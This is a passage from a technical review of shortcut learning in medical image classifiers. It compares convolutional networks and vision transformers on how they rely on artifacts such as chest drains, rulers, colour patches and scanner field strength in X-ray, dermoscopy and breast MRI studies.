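| ViT-small, ImageNet then chest CT | 0.797 | 0.770 | 0.872 | 0.719 |

The ViT again depended far more on pre-training than the CNN did. With ImageNet weights, the two were almost equal on the NIH and PadChest images, and each led on one of the other two sets. Further training without labels on 100,000 chest X-rays from another source improved the ViT on all four sets. Training on chest CT scans instead made it slightly worse, so medical images help only if they resemble the target images.

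A transformer had the best result, but this can't be attributed to its architecture because only the ViT had medical pre-training and Krones used different fine-tuning code for each network. In a side test on the NIH images, switching between the two sets of code changed one ViT's average AUC over 14 findings from 0.790 to 0.802. That change is about half the gap between the two ImageNet networks on the same average (0.803 for ResNet50 and 0.778 for the ViT).

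These figures also don't measure artifact reliance. The experiments with masked lungs showed that a low AUC at another hospital isn't enough to reveal a shortcut, and a high AUC doesn't rule one out, because a network that uses ECG cables as a sign of a collapsed lung could do well at any hospital where the sickest patients have them.

If pre-training helps because the network learns the cue as a separate thing, as Neuhaus and colleagues propose, then pre-training on general photographs may help with rulers, which appear in them, and much less with chest drains on X-rays. Pre-training on X-rays labelled only by disease could even strengthen the link between drain and diagnosis before fine-tuning begins. Pre-training without labels wouldn't teach that link directly, but it could give the network a clear representation of drains that it then uses in fine-tuning. Neither Krones nor Matsoukas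 and colleagues tested these predictions.

The same uncertainty applies to medical foundation models, networks pre-trained on a broad medical collection for use in many tasks. Pedersen and colleagues' work on MedCLIP compared X-rays with and without drains, but their model used a CNN to process the images. Testing the effect of architecture would require training a transformer version on the same X-rays and reports, then comparing both models on the same images with drains added or removed.

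## What do experiments on skin-lesion images show?

Skin images are well suited to testing directly whether a classifier relies on artifacts, because researchers can paste in or paint over separate objects such as rulers, ink lines and coloured patches. Such tests have shown that both CNNs and transformers use artifacts. It is still unclear which family relies on them more, because most tests cover only one family, and those that include both changed something other than a single known artifact.

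### How common the artifacts are

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes the largest public collections of dermoscopy images. In *DermArtifactDB*, Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) labelled seven kinds of artifact in 19,000 images from ISIC 2019 and in two smaller collections, PH2 (200 images from a Portuguese hospital) and Derm7pt (1,011 images from a dermoscopy atlas). The table gives the share of images with each of four artifacts.

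| Artifact | ISIC 2019 | PH2 | Derm7pt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 56.8% | 37.5% | 64.8% |
| Bubbles in the contact gel | 37.2% | 34.0% | 76.2% |
| Dark corners | 32.7% | 92.0% | 1.7% |
| Ruler marks | 20.3% | none | infrequent |

Wegley and colleagues found rulers in only 13.6% of ISIC 2019 images (3,445 of 25,331). The choice of images can't explain this difference, since 20.3% of 19,000 is about 3,860 images, more than Wegley and colleagues found in the whole dataset. The criteria probably differ, since Gómez-Martínez and colleagues counted a ruler even if only one tick mark was visible.

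Their artifact labels came from two automatic detectors, and a dermatologist and a computer-vision researcher reviewed the cases where the detectors disagreed. The team also checked a random sample of the labels the detectors agreed on, and corrected 2.8% of those from ISIC 2019. The two reviewers agreed most on patches and rulers and least on gel borders and gel bubbles. A label records only that an artifact is visible, so one stray hair counts the same as hair across the whole mole.

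Like the counts by Wegley and colleagues, these percentages don't show how well an artifact predicts the diagnosis. Both sets of annotations identify the images, so anyone could match the artifacts with the diagnoses, but the published summaries count artifacts only by collection.

The differences between collections matter because researchers use PH2 and Derm7pt as outside tests for networks trained on ISIC 2019, as in *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022). Dark corners appear in 92% of PH2 images and under 2% of Derm7pt images. A network that used them as a sign of melanoma could therefore raise more false alarms on PH2, even if it assessed the moles themselves equally well in both collections.

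### The coloured patch

The clearest link between an artifact and a diagnosis involves coloured patches. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, downloaded 21,804 images from the ISIC archive and found patches in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. Every lesion with a patch in these data is therefore benign, while the absence of a patch only raises the probability of cancer from 11.5% to 19.5%.

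They used VGG16, an older CNN, with pre-trained weights. They froze its convolutional layers and trained only the final classification layers, so any shortcut had to use features the network had already learned from general photographs.

To measure the classifier's reliance on patches, they added patches to malignant test images and removed them from benign ones. They discarded malignant images where the added patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of 492. To remove patches, they used an inpainting network, which fills a gap with plausible skin. The classifier counted a lesion as malignant if its predicted probability of cancer was at least 0.4. As a control, they trained a second classifier on training images with all the patches painted out.

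| Test images | Standard training | Trained without patches |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, unaltered: correct | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch inserted: correct | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Benign with a patch: correct | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch painted out: correct | 78.8% | 99.3% |

Inserting a patch made the standard classifier miss nearly four in five of the cancers it had previously detected. Painting ordinary skin over the same area had little effect, so the patch's position did not cause the misses.

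The control classifier had no opportunity to learn that patches go with benign lesions, yet inserting one still lowered its sensitivity (the share of cancers it detects) by about 33 points. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches were unfamiliar to it and made its output unreliable. A large response to an inserted object therefore does not prove that a classifier has learned a shortcut. The removal test gives clearer evidence here, because painting out a patch changed the standard classifier's predicted probability by 0.268 on average and the control's by only 0.044.

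The shortcut also raised the standard classifier's specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly labels benign, on ordinary test images. Specificity was 75.0% for all benign lesions but only 53.7% for those without a patch. Part of that gap exists because the lesions with patches were easier to classify. Even after the patches were removed, the classifier labeled 78.8% of them correctly. Based on these figures, painting out every patch would lower overall specificity from 75% to about 65%, so the shortcut itself added about ten points.

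### Ink, rulers and dark corners

Patches push a classifier towards "benign", but several other artifacts push it towards "melanoma". *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test by Winkler and colleagues in which surgical skin markings cut a certified CNN's specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%. *OASIS* (2026) reports that Winkler and colleagues also found that scale bars at the edge of the image increase false alarms.

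Nauta and colleagues mention that rulers occur more often with malignant lesions in their data, plausibly because clinicians mark and measure the lesions that worry them. In a few images, their classifier's cancer score dropped when the inpainting happened to cover a ruler, but this is only anecdotal evidence that the classifier relies on rulers.

*Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes a classifier that caught most melanomas but raised many false alarms, and attributes this to a tendency to mistake dark corners for melanoma. A low decision threshold would produce the same pattern. The stronger evidence is that superimposing synthetic dark corners reduced the false alarms.

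A classifier may miss a cancer if it uses patches as evidence that a lesion is benign, and it may lead to unnecessary biopsies if it uses ink or rulers as evidence of malignancy.

*A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations* (Jin and Ghassemi, 2025) compared artifacts by inserting them one at a time with a diffusion model, which produced pairs of images with and without each artifact. The study used ISIC 2018, PH2 and HAM10000. HAM10000 contains 10,015 dermoscopy images and is also part of ISIC 2019. Classifiers responded most to ink, rulers and patches. Hair is far more common than rulers in ISIC 2019, so an artifact's frequency doesn't determine how much it disturbs a classifier.

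This ranking fits what Burgert and colleagues' results on local shape would predict for older CNNs. However, PH2 contains no rulers or patches, so a classifier trained only on PH2 could not have learned a shortcut from them. It would be responding to an unfamiliar object, as in Nauta and colleagues' control.

Jin and Ghassemi also found that training on whole images gave better results than training on the lesion or the background alone. The area around a lesion evidently helps, but it contains most of the artifacts as well as healthy skin, which is a legitimate basis for comparison. Their results rank artifacts but provide little evidence about which backbone is safer.

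### Differences among convolutional designs

In *Comparison of convolutional neural network architectures for robustness against common artefacts*, Katsch, Rinner and Tschandl (2022) compared three architectures, all convolutional. ResNet34 classifies the whole image. Faster R-CNN finds each object and draws a box around it, and Mask R-CNN also traces the object's outline. The researchers made templates of common artifacts and superimposed them on HAM10000 images.

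When every test image had an added artifact, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.030 for ResNet34, 0.045 for Faster R-CNN and 0.011 for Mask R-CNN. Mask R-CNN is essentially Faster R-CNN with an extra branch that predicts outlines, so its advantage probably comes from learning which pixels belong to the lesion. Training with boxes alone, as in Faster R-CNN, gave no such benefit. A transformer trained with lesion outlines might gain as much, but this experiment can't show that.

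The losses became statistically significant only when at least 40% of the test images had added artifacts. Many real artifacts, including rulers in ISIC 2019, are rarer than this, so a test on an ordinary mix of images could easily miss their effect.

This experiment, like the corruption tests by Oh and colleagues, measures disruption more than reliance on a shortcut. Katsch and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to the problem in real image collections. They superimposed artifacts on the training images of only one class, which creates a spurious correlation, and found that this also reduced performance.

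### Removing hair for CNNs and a ViT

*SkinGenBench* (Pritam, O and Jain, 2025) included both convolutional and transformer backbones. It used 14,116 dermoscopy images in five classes, mostly from HAM10000, and prepared them in two ways. The basic version only resized, flipped and rotated the images. To remove hair and ruler marks, the other version first applied DullRazor, an algorithm that finds thin dark lines and fills them with colours from the surrounding pixels.

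They fine-tuned five networks on each version, all with ImageNet-1k pre-training and the same settings. The table shows the results without synthetic training images. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and sensitivity in one score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

| Network | Melanoma F1, basic | Melanoma F1, DullRazor | Change | Change in mean F1 over all classes |
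|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.7401 | 0.7266 | −0.0135 | −0.0164 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.5863 | 0.5616 | −0.0247 | −0.0099 |
| VGG-16 | 0.6735 | 0.6431 | −0.0304 | −0.0242 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.7362 | 0.7034 | −0.0328 | −0.0092 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.6354 | 0.5768 | −0.0586 | −0.0253 |

Pritam and colleagues observed that Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented with DullRazor or synthetic images, especially in ViT-B/16. They attribute this to fine-grained noise from artifact removal and image generation, which they believe disrupts the transformer's attention.

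The study's accuracy figures don't support this explanation. If DullRazor disrupted attention in particular, the ViT should have lost more performance than the CNNs. But it lost the least on melanoma, where its AUC rose slightly, from 0.9632 to 0.9655, while the AUCs of all four CNNs fell. Averaged over all classes, it lost more than the two ResNets but less than VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0.

Their description of the heat maps is also inconsistent. They list images that a diffusion model made from DullRazor-cleaned data among those with fragmented maps, but then describe the maps for the same images as smoother and closer to those for unaltered photographs. They blame both DullRazor and the diffusion model for the noise, and these images had gone through both. Heat maps from convolutional and transformer models aren't directly comparable anyway.

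The differences in accuracy are also too small to establish that the ViT tolerates hair removal better. The reported sensitivities match a test set of 313 melanomas, of which ViT-B/16 detected 215 with basic preparation and 210 with DullRazor. ResNet-50's count fell from 233 to 217, and ResNet-18's from 158 to 155. The ViT's count fell by two more than ResNet-18's, although the ViT did better on F1. Each result also appears to come from a single training run.

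A drop in accuracy after artifact removal has two competing explanations. The classifiers may have been using hair or rulers as a shortcut, or DullRazor may have erased thin dark lines that belong to the lesion, such as parts of the pigment network. Pritam and colleagues favour the second explanation. Deciding between them would require training each network on the original images, then removing only the hair outside the lesion and recording how the predictions change.

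Pritam and colleagues also report that synthetic melanomas raised the ViT's melanoma F1 to about 0.88, the highest of the five. Part of this gain may come from a different test set. The sensitivities in these experiments are consistent with 613 melanomas rather than the earlier 313, which suggests that the test set included about 300 extra melanoma images, perhaps synthetic. The results in the table are a safer basis for comparing the networks.

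### A transformer that relied on redness

Transformers can depend strongly on artifacts in skin images too. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) studied WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP adapted to skin lesions. Its transformer backbone summarises each image as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers trained a linear classifier on these embeddings to separate melanoma from other lesions in ISIC 2019.

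To find out what the classifier used, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates an internal vector $\mathbf{x}$ of the backbone as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i$$

Each direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ ideally corresponds to one visual feature, $a_i$ is the strength of that feature in the image, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. The influence of component $j$ on an output $y$ is approximately

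$$R_j \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

A component is influential if it is strongly present and the output is sensitive to it. Two of the most influential components for "not melanoma" responded to red and pink tones in the background. They contributed an average of 4.9% and 2.8% of the total influence.

The researchers then changed the amount of red in the test images. Adding red reduced accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The mean of the two accuracies fell only from 74.3% to about 71.4%, so reporting the mean alone would have hidden most of the effect. Evidently, a component with a small average share of the influence can still cause many errors when the colour of the images changes.

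Reddening the whole image is a less clean edit than inserting a patch because it also changes the colour of the lesion, and Dreyer and colleagues note that redness within a lesion can be a valid sign of melanoma. The case for a shortcut is stronger because the influential components responded to the background, and redness in them counted as evidence against melanoma. The researchers also trained a classifier with random variation along the red direction, and it lost only 5.1 points on melanomas when they added red.

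Reliance on colour balance may be a common problem. DeGrave and colleagues audited five dermatology classifiers. According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, the classifiers relied on the image's colour balance and the texture of the background skin, as well as on pigmentation within the lesion.

The transformer's loss of about 21 points is not directly comparable with the loss of nearly 70 points in Nauta and colleagues' VGG16. The patch was a perfect sign of a benign lesion in their training data, while redness was at most a partial one. The artifacts also differed in size and form, and one classifier had to detect any skin cancer and the other only melanoma. In both experiments, the researchers kept the backbone fixed and trained only what followed it, so neither convolution nor attention prevented the final layers from learning the shortcut.

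### Following a planted border through the layers

Nobody knows in advance how much a given classifier relies on natural artifacts, so Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, used an artificial one. They trained ten VGG-16 networks on ISIC 2019 after adding a dark circular border, like the view through a microscope, to a chosen share of the melanoma images. The share ranged from 0% to 90% across the networks.

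Their method, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer's features comes from each artifact. It has four steps:

1. Pass a set of test images with known diagnoses and artifacts through the network, and record the features in one layer.
2. Use partial least squares, a statistical technique, to find independent directions in those features that vary with the artifacts and diagnoses.
3. Divide the variance along each direction among the artifacts and diagnoses. If two of them could explain the same variance, assign it to the stronger one.
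4. Add up the shares across all directions, and report whatever remains as unexplained.

The shares in each layer sum to one:

$$\sum_a s_a + \sum_d s_d + s_0 = 1, \qquad \text{relative importance of } a = \frac{s_a}{\sum_{a'} s_{a'} + \sum_d s_d}$$

Here $s_a$ is the share of variance explained by artifact $a$, $s_d$ is the share explained by diagnosis $d$ and $s_0$ is the unexplained share. In a hypothetical example where the border explains 30% of the variance, the diagnoses explain 40% and the remaining 30% is unexplained, the border's relative importance is 30/70, or 43%.

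As the border became more common among the melanomas in training, its relative importance in the network's output rose from about 0% to 43%. Rane and colleagues separately measured how much of the network's accuracy depended on the border, and that rose too. They tested all ten networks on the same images, with a border on 10% of the melanomas, so the increase had to come from the networks.

The early layers encoded the border even in the network trained without it, because the border was visible in the test images. That network filtered it out over the last few layers, whereas in a network trained with the border on 40% of melanomas, the border still accounted for a large share of the variation at the output. Lucieri and colleagues had likewise recovered features from classifiers that didn't use them.

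Linear probes, small classifiers that researchers train to detect an artifact from a layer's features, don't distinguish between encoding an artifact and using it. Rane and colleagues tested the network trained without the border on image sets where the border was increasingly correlated with melanoma. This network couldn't have learned the shortcut, and ICON gave the border less than 1% in the last two layers. The probe's score, however, rose with the correlation and reached 12%. Researchers who compare backbones using probes could therefore mistake a correlation in the test images for reliance on the artifact.

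ICON needs only the features of each layer, so researchers could apply it to a ViT, but the skin experiments used only VGG-16. The method is also linear, so if one backbone encoded an artifact in a more complicated way than the other, ICON would count part of the artifact's effect as unexplained, and that backbone would look safer than it is. One check would be to add the border at the same rates for both backbones and measure how much accuracy each loses.

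### The closest comparison of CNNs and ViTs

Rahman and colleagues tested CNNs and ViTs on the same edited skin images, but the edits changed signs of disease, not artifacts. They trained ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and ViT-B/16 on ISIC 2020 with two random seeds each, and the six classifiers reached AUCs between 0.870 and 0.913. They then used a diffusion model to generate series of lesion images in which one clinical feature, such as pigmentation or blood vessels, became gradually stronger, and recorded how each classifier's log-odds of melanoma changed.

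Increasing the pigmentation feature raised the log-odds in all six classifiers, by between 1.90 and 4.16. With nine more classifiers trained using new seeds, the log-odds rose in all 15, by an average of 3.12. They also rose in all six classifiers trained on HAM10000, by an average of 4.01. The largest effect therefore had the same direction in CNNs and ViTs.

Each classifier also had a profile of responses to the seven features. The average rank correlation between profiles was 0.88 for classifiers with the same architecture and different seeds, and 0.72 for different classifiers. This suggests that architecture somewhat influences which features a classifier uses, although profiles also vary between training runs of the same architecture.

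The edits also changed features they were not meant to change. According to a separate network's measurements, the pigmentation setting changed the blue-white veil, another sign of melanoma, more than it changed pigmentation. Before the researchers corrected the diffusion model, about 80% of its images in one test also had colours outside the normal range for real photographs. Any study that inserts artifacts with a diffusion model needs to check for such colour changes. Pasting in a real ruler or patch changes fewer other features of the image.

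As controls, the team trained 16 classifiers to detect one known feature each, 12 with a ResNet-50 backbone and four with ViT-B/16. The edited images led to the correct feature in all 16. The team also tried TCAV, a common method that measures how sensitive an output is to a direction in the network's features. It passed this control for 11 of the 12 ResNets but none of the four ViTs. Someone who used only TCAV could wrongly conclude that the ViTs ignored features they had learned to detect.

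As another control, Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled diagnoses, which left no real task to learn. Some of these classifiers still responded significantly to the edits, so a statistically significant response doesn't establish that a classifier has learned to use a feature. Nauta and colleagues' control showed the same for a drop after inserting a patch. After Rahman and colleagues adjusted for the different scales of the classifiers' outputs, the melanoma classifiers responded to pigmentation about four times as strongly as the shuffled ones.

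The adjustment matters because log-odds, like probabilities, aren't on the same scale in every network. The log-odds of three ResNet-50 controls for pigmentation moved by only 0.3 to 0.9, while those of controls for other features moved by 4.4 to 8.5. The small responses, which came from networks whose outputs varied little on any image, were clear after scaling.

The same design would work for artifacts. Researchers could train both backbones on the same images with a ruler, ink mark or patch linked to one diagnosis, and train matching controls with the artifact appearing equally often with every diagnosis. They could then add and remove the artifact in identical test images and compare the scaled changes over several seeds. The controls would distinguish a learned shortcut from a reaction to an object that covers part of the skin. Their training images would also contain the artifact, so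 their reaction to it would not be due to its novelty.

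## What do experiments on radiographs and MRI show?

Three teams have compared the convolutional DenseNet121 with the transformer DeiT-B on chest X-rays, using much of the same public data. Their results conflict even on ordinary accuracy. The clearest experiment with a known shortcut used breast MRI, and both convolutional networks and transformers failed almost completely.

### Hidden subgroups

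In *Data-efficient Image Transformer (DeiT-B) for Radiograph Disease Classification (chest and upper extremity)*, Murphy, Venkatesh and colleagues (2022) compare DeiT-B with three CNNs (DenseNet121, ResNet152 and EfficientNetB7), all pre-trained on ImageNet. They tried 128 combinations of settings, then fine-tuned the networks to recognise 14 findings in the NIH chest X-rays or to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of the arm and hand. Their companion description of the data, *Radiograph Classification Study Dataset and Splits* (2022), lists further tests on 25,000 chest X-rays from each of three other collections (CheXpert, PadChest and MIMIC-CXR). They did not test the arm and hand networks on data from an outside source.

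One aim was to compare how much hidden stratification affects convolutional and transformer networks. Hidden stratification occurs when a label such as "pneumothorax" covers subgroups that nobody has labelled separately, and a network does much worse on some of them than on others. The chest-drain study is the standard example.

*Comparison of Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks in Medical Image Analysis*, a systematic review from 2024, reports that the CNNs, especially DenseNet121, were slightly more accurate, while the transformer was less susceptible to hidden stratification. Yanagawa, Ito and colleagues (2023) report the same outcome in their review, *New trend in artificial intelligence-based assistive technology for thoracic imaging*, but add that the differences in accuracy were small and perhaps not clinically significant, and that the transformer's advantage applied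 to "specific kinds" of hidden stratification.

Neither review gives an AUC for any subgroup, nor do the team's descriptions of the model and data. They support a claim about the direction of the effect, but not about its size. Murphy and colleagues list susceptibility to hidden stratification among the topics that need further study.

A smaller gap between subgroups isn't always an improvement. In the drain study, DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without, a gap of 0.17. A hypothetical transformer that scored 0.86 with drains and 0.77 without would have a gap of only 0.09, but it would be no better at finding untreated patients and worse at finding treated ones. The CNNs were more accurate overall, so the transformer's smaller gap could have arisen in this way.

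Small subgroups also make such gaps uncertain. If healthy images far outnumber the $n$ diseased ones, the standard error of an AUC of $A$ is approximately

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A} - A^2\right)}$$

With 100 undrained pneumothoraces and an AUC of 0.80, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.05. Comparing the gaps of two networks involves four such AUCs, although some of the error cancels because both networks score the same images. With a subgroup of that size, a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between the gaps would be weak evidence that the networks differ.

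The 2024 review also defines hidden stratification as prediction from incidental features unrelated to the disease. This describes a shortcut, but a gap between subgroups doesn't by itself prove that a model uses one. A transformer could have a smaller gap because it relies less on drains or because it is better at detecting small pneumothoraces that haven't been drained.

The tuning was unusually thorough, at 1,789 hours of processor time. However, it included Mixup and CutMix, the augmentations that changed the gap between a transformer and a CNN by tens of points in Ghosal and Li's experiments on bird photographs. If the tuned DeiT-B and DenseNet121 used different augmentations, part of any difference in their subgroup gaps may come from the augmentations rather than the architecture. The team also ran each combination of settings only once.

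### Drains in a transformer's heat maps

Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, trained the same pair of networks on four collections of chest X-rays and found a different ranking. For pneumothorax, DeiT-B had an AUC of 0.95 on the NIH images and DenseNet-121 had 0.83. The two scored almost the same on a Vietnamese collection (0.84 and 0.83), and the CNN scored slightly higher on a third set, SIIM-ACR (0.87 against 0.85). The transformer was allowed up to 500 passes through the training data and the CNN up to 30, although both could stop early.

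The heat maps are more informative about drains. Wollek and colleagues made two kinds for the transformer, Grad-CAM and TMME. TMME weights each attention head by its effect on the chosen diagnosis, then multiplies the attention maps of all layers together. In some X-rays, both methods marked a chest drain instead of the pneumothorax. The researchers call this a strong bias towards drains, but they don't count the images where it happened or give separate accuracy figures for X-rays with and without drains.

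A second test makes these maps more credible than most. The researchers replaced squares of the image, in order of their TMME ranking, with squares from an image that the network confidently classified as disease-free. They summarised the network's remaining confidence as the area under a curve. On SIIM-ACR, this area was 0.04 when they replaced the highest-ranked squares first and 0.67 when they replaced the lowest-ranked first. On average, the prediction therefore depended on the regions that TMME marked, so a marked drain probably influenced the diagnosis. Three radiologists who used the maps also noticed the network's attention to drains.

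This is good evidence that a transformer can rely on drains. These tests examined only the transformer's predictions, so they don't show whether DeiT-B relied on drains more than DenseNet-121 did.

### Stability under flips and contrast changes

In Chan's *Vision Transformers are More Robust to Real-World Medical Image Variations*, a 2024 conference abstract, DeiT-B and DenseNet121 performed almost equally on the NIH images, with average AUCs between 0.78 and 0.79 over 14 findings. Chan then altered the 25,596 test images in seven ways: inverting the greys, flipping vertically, flipping horizontally, rotating, resizing, changing the brightness, and changing the contrast.

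The transformer kept a significantly higher AUC under most of these changes. Its predictions also changed less under all of them, as measured by the Jaccard loss. If $P$ is the set of findings that a network reports for the original image and $P'$ the set for the altered one, the loss is

$$J = 1 - \frac{|P \cap P'|}{|P \cup P'|}$$

A network that predicts pneumothorax and fluid for the original image but only pneumothorax for the altered one has a loss of 1/2. With so many test images, even a small difference in average loss can be highly statistically significant.

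Chan's finding agrees in direction with the corruption tests by Oh and colleagues. It doesn't contradict their shift test, in which DeiT-Small was less consistent than the CNNs, because Chan did not shift the images.

Chan concludes that transformers may be more durable in real use. That is reasonable for changes in image processing, but it doesn't follow that they depend less on drains or rulers. Write a network's score as

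$$s = w_d\,d + w_a\,a$$

where $d$ is the visible evidence of disease, $a$ the visible evidence of an artifact, and the weights show how much the network uses each. In an invented X-ray, $d = 2$ and $a = 1$. Lower contrast makes the faint edge of the lung harder to see, so $d$ drops to 1, while the bright drain remains as clear as before. A network that uses only the lung ($w_d = 1$, $w_a = 0$) sees its score fall from 2 to 1. A network that uses only the drain ($w_d = 0$, $w_a = 2$) has a score of 2 both times. The network with the shortcut is the more stable of the two.

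The comparison never varies whether a drain is present, because both versions of an X-ray show the drain or neither does. But Chan did vary some image-wide artifacts. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, inverted greys distinguished two hospital departments. A network whose output doesn't change when the greys are inverted can't be using that cue. Similarly, a stable output when the image is flipped is some evidence against a shortcut that depends on an object's location. The networks might still learn such a cue from images in which it predicted the disease.

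### Field strength and orientation in breast MRI

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) tied known cues to the label and trained convolutional and transformer models on the same images. They used MRI scans of more than 900 women with invasive breast cancer, all treated at one university hospital. The task was to tell which slices contained the tumour. The team discarded the slices just beside each tumour because their correct label is unclear.

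The researchers first set aside 6,788 slices from 150 randomly chosen patients for testing. Among the remaining patients, they took all tumour slices from those with one characteristic and all tumour-free slices from those with another. In the version based on the scanner's magnetic field strength, every training slice with a tumour came from a 1.5 tesla (T) scanner and every slice without one came from a 3 T scanner. The validation images had the same link, but the test images did not.

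ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 both started from ImageNet weights. For each network, the team tried every combination of three optimisers, four learning rates and three levels of weight decay, and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. The table gives the accuracies for each cue.

| Cue tied to the label | Training slices | ResNet-50, validation | ResNet-50, test | ViT-B/16, validation | ViT-B/16, test |
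|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 150 patients | 6,490 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| None, 400 patients | 19,252 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Type of surgery | 7,860 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Ethnicity | 4,974 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Menopause | 10,488 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Field strength | 9,562 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Vertical orientation | 24,138 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

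When the cue was field strength or orientation, both networks had almost perfect accuracy in validation but were close to chance in the test. Won and colleagues repeated these two experiments ten times with different patients and got the same pattern, and validation accuracy was near 100% after a few passes through the data. People can't tell 1.5 T and 3 T images apart by eye, so nobody would have found the field-strength shortcut by looking through the scans.

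Two columns in the published results are labelled positive and negative predictive value, but the figures appear to be sensitivity and specificity. In every test, accuracy is the average of the two, as it would be for sensitivity and specificity if half of the slices contained a tumour. In the orientation test, the two values are 0.04 and 1.00, and accuracy is 0.52. If these were predictive values, only about 2% of the test slices would contain tumours, whereas the results without a cue, on the same slices, imply about half.

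In the orientation experiment, sensitivity was much worse than the accuracy of 0.52 suggests. ResNet-50 detected 4% of the tumours and ViT-B/16 detected 5%, while both classified every tumour-free slice correctly. Apparently, nearly all test slices had the orientation that went with "no tumour" in training. In the tumour slices, orientation therefore conflicted with the correct label, and both networks nearly always predicted the label associated with the orientation.

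The same figures indicate how well the networks in the field-strength experiment could still detect disease. If a network used only field strength, its sensitivity and specificity would add up to 1, provided that 1.5 T scanners supplied the same share of test slices with and without tumours. If that share were 60%, for example, the network would label 60% of each kind as tumours, giving a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.40. The sum was 1.03 for ResNet-50 and 1.09 for ViT-B/16, compared with 1.54 and 1.63 for the networks trained on 400 patients without a cue. ViT-B/16 may have retained slightly more ability to detect tumours, but Won and colleagues don't report whether this small lead held across the ten repetitions.

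Scanners with different field strengths can also differ in manufacturer and imaging protocol, so the networks could have used any of these differences.

#### Why a perfect cue hides differences

The two networks could differ considerably in how readily they adopt a shortcut and still produce these results. When the cue and the evidence of disease are independent for a given diagnosis, their contributions to the log-odds add. If the cue matches the label in a proportion $p$ of the training images, and both diagnoses are equally common, the correct contribution from the cue is

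$$\pm\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is 2.2 for $p = 0.9$ and 4.6 for $p = 0.99$, and has no upper limit for $p = 1$. Suppose one network typically extracts evidence worth 3 from the tumour and another extracts evidence worth only 1. At $p = 0.9$, the first still classifies a conflicting image correctly, since $3 - 2.2$ is positive, but the second gets it wrong. At $p = 1$, no training image conflicts with the cue, so the cue's weight can grow past 3, and both networks then misclassify the conflicting image.

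The real features may also stop improving. With the label written as $y = \pm 1$, the usual loss for one image is $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$, and the strength of its training signal is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{ys}}$$

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the score $s$ has magnitude 0.5 at the start of training, when $s = 0$. Once the cue has raised $ys$ to 5, the magnitude is 0.007, so little gradient remains for learning about tumours. In Pinto and colleagues' test on ordinary photographs, perfectly predictive digits had the same effect.

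The orientation result neither supports nor refutes the prediction that a ViT should learn geometric shortcuts more easily than a CNN. A CNN has no difficulty with this cue because its filters, though shared across positions, are still sensitive to flips. For example, a filter for a bright edge above a dark area responds differently when the image is upside down. Testing several values of $p$, such as 0.6, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99, could show whether one network learns the shortcut at a lower $p$ than the other.

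#### The weaker cues

Ethnicity, menopause and type of surgery were as closely tied to the label in training as field strength was. They are weaker shortcuts only because they are harder to see in a slice, so the networks can differ in how much they rely on them.

In the menopause experiment, ResNet-50 fell from 0.85 in validation to 0.71 in the test, while ViT-B/16 fell only from 0.71 to 0.69. The smaller drop is weak evidence that the transformer is more robust, because ViT-B/16 had learned little. Its accuracy on its own training images was 0.67, against 0.91 for ResNet-50, and a network that can't fit its training data will show little difference between validation and test.

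The comparison with networks trained without a cue reverses the ranking. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 reached test accuracies of 0.77 and 0.79 when trained on 6,490 slices with no cue. Their accuracies were 0.71 and 0.69 when trained on more slices with the menopause cue, losses of six and ten percentage points. The ethnicity cue led to losses of five and eight points, although that training set was smaller. The surgery cue barely affected either network.

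These rankings are uncertain. Slices from one patient resemble each other, so 6,788 slices carry much less information than 6,788 separate patients would. In the extreme case, where a network classifies a patient's slices either all correctly or all incorrectly, the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 0.75 is about seven percentage points either way. Won and colleagues also report ten repetitions only for the two strong cues. The results for the weaker cues do show that the gap between validation and test accuracy can make a poorly trained network look resistant to shortcuts.

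### Stamped text and attention heads

Stamped text is one of the most familiar artifacts in X-rays. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for the parts of a transformer that respond to it.

#### Finding the head

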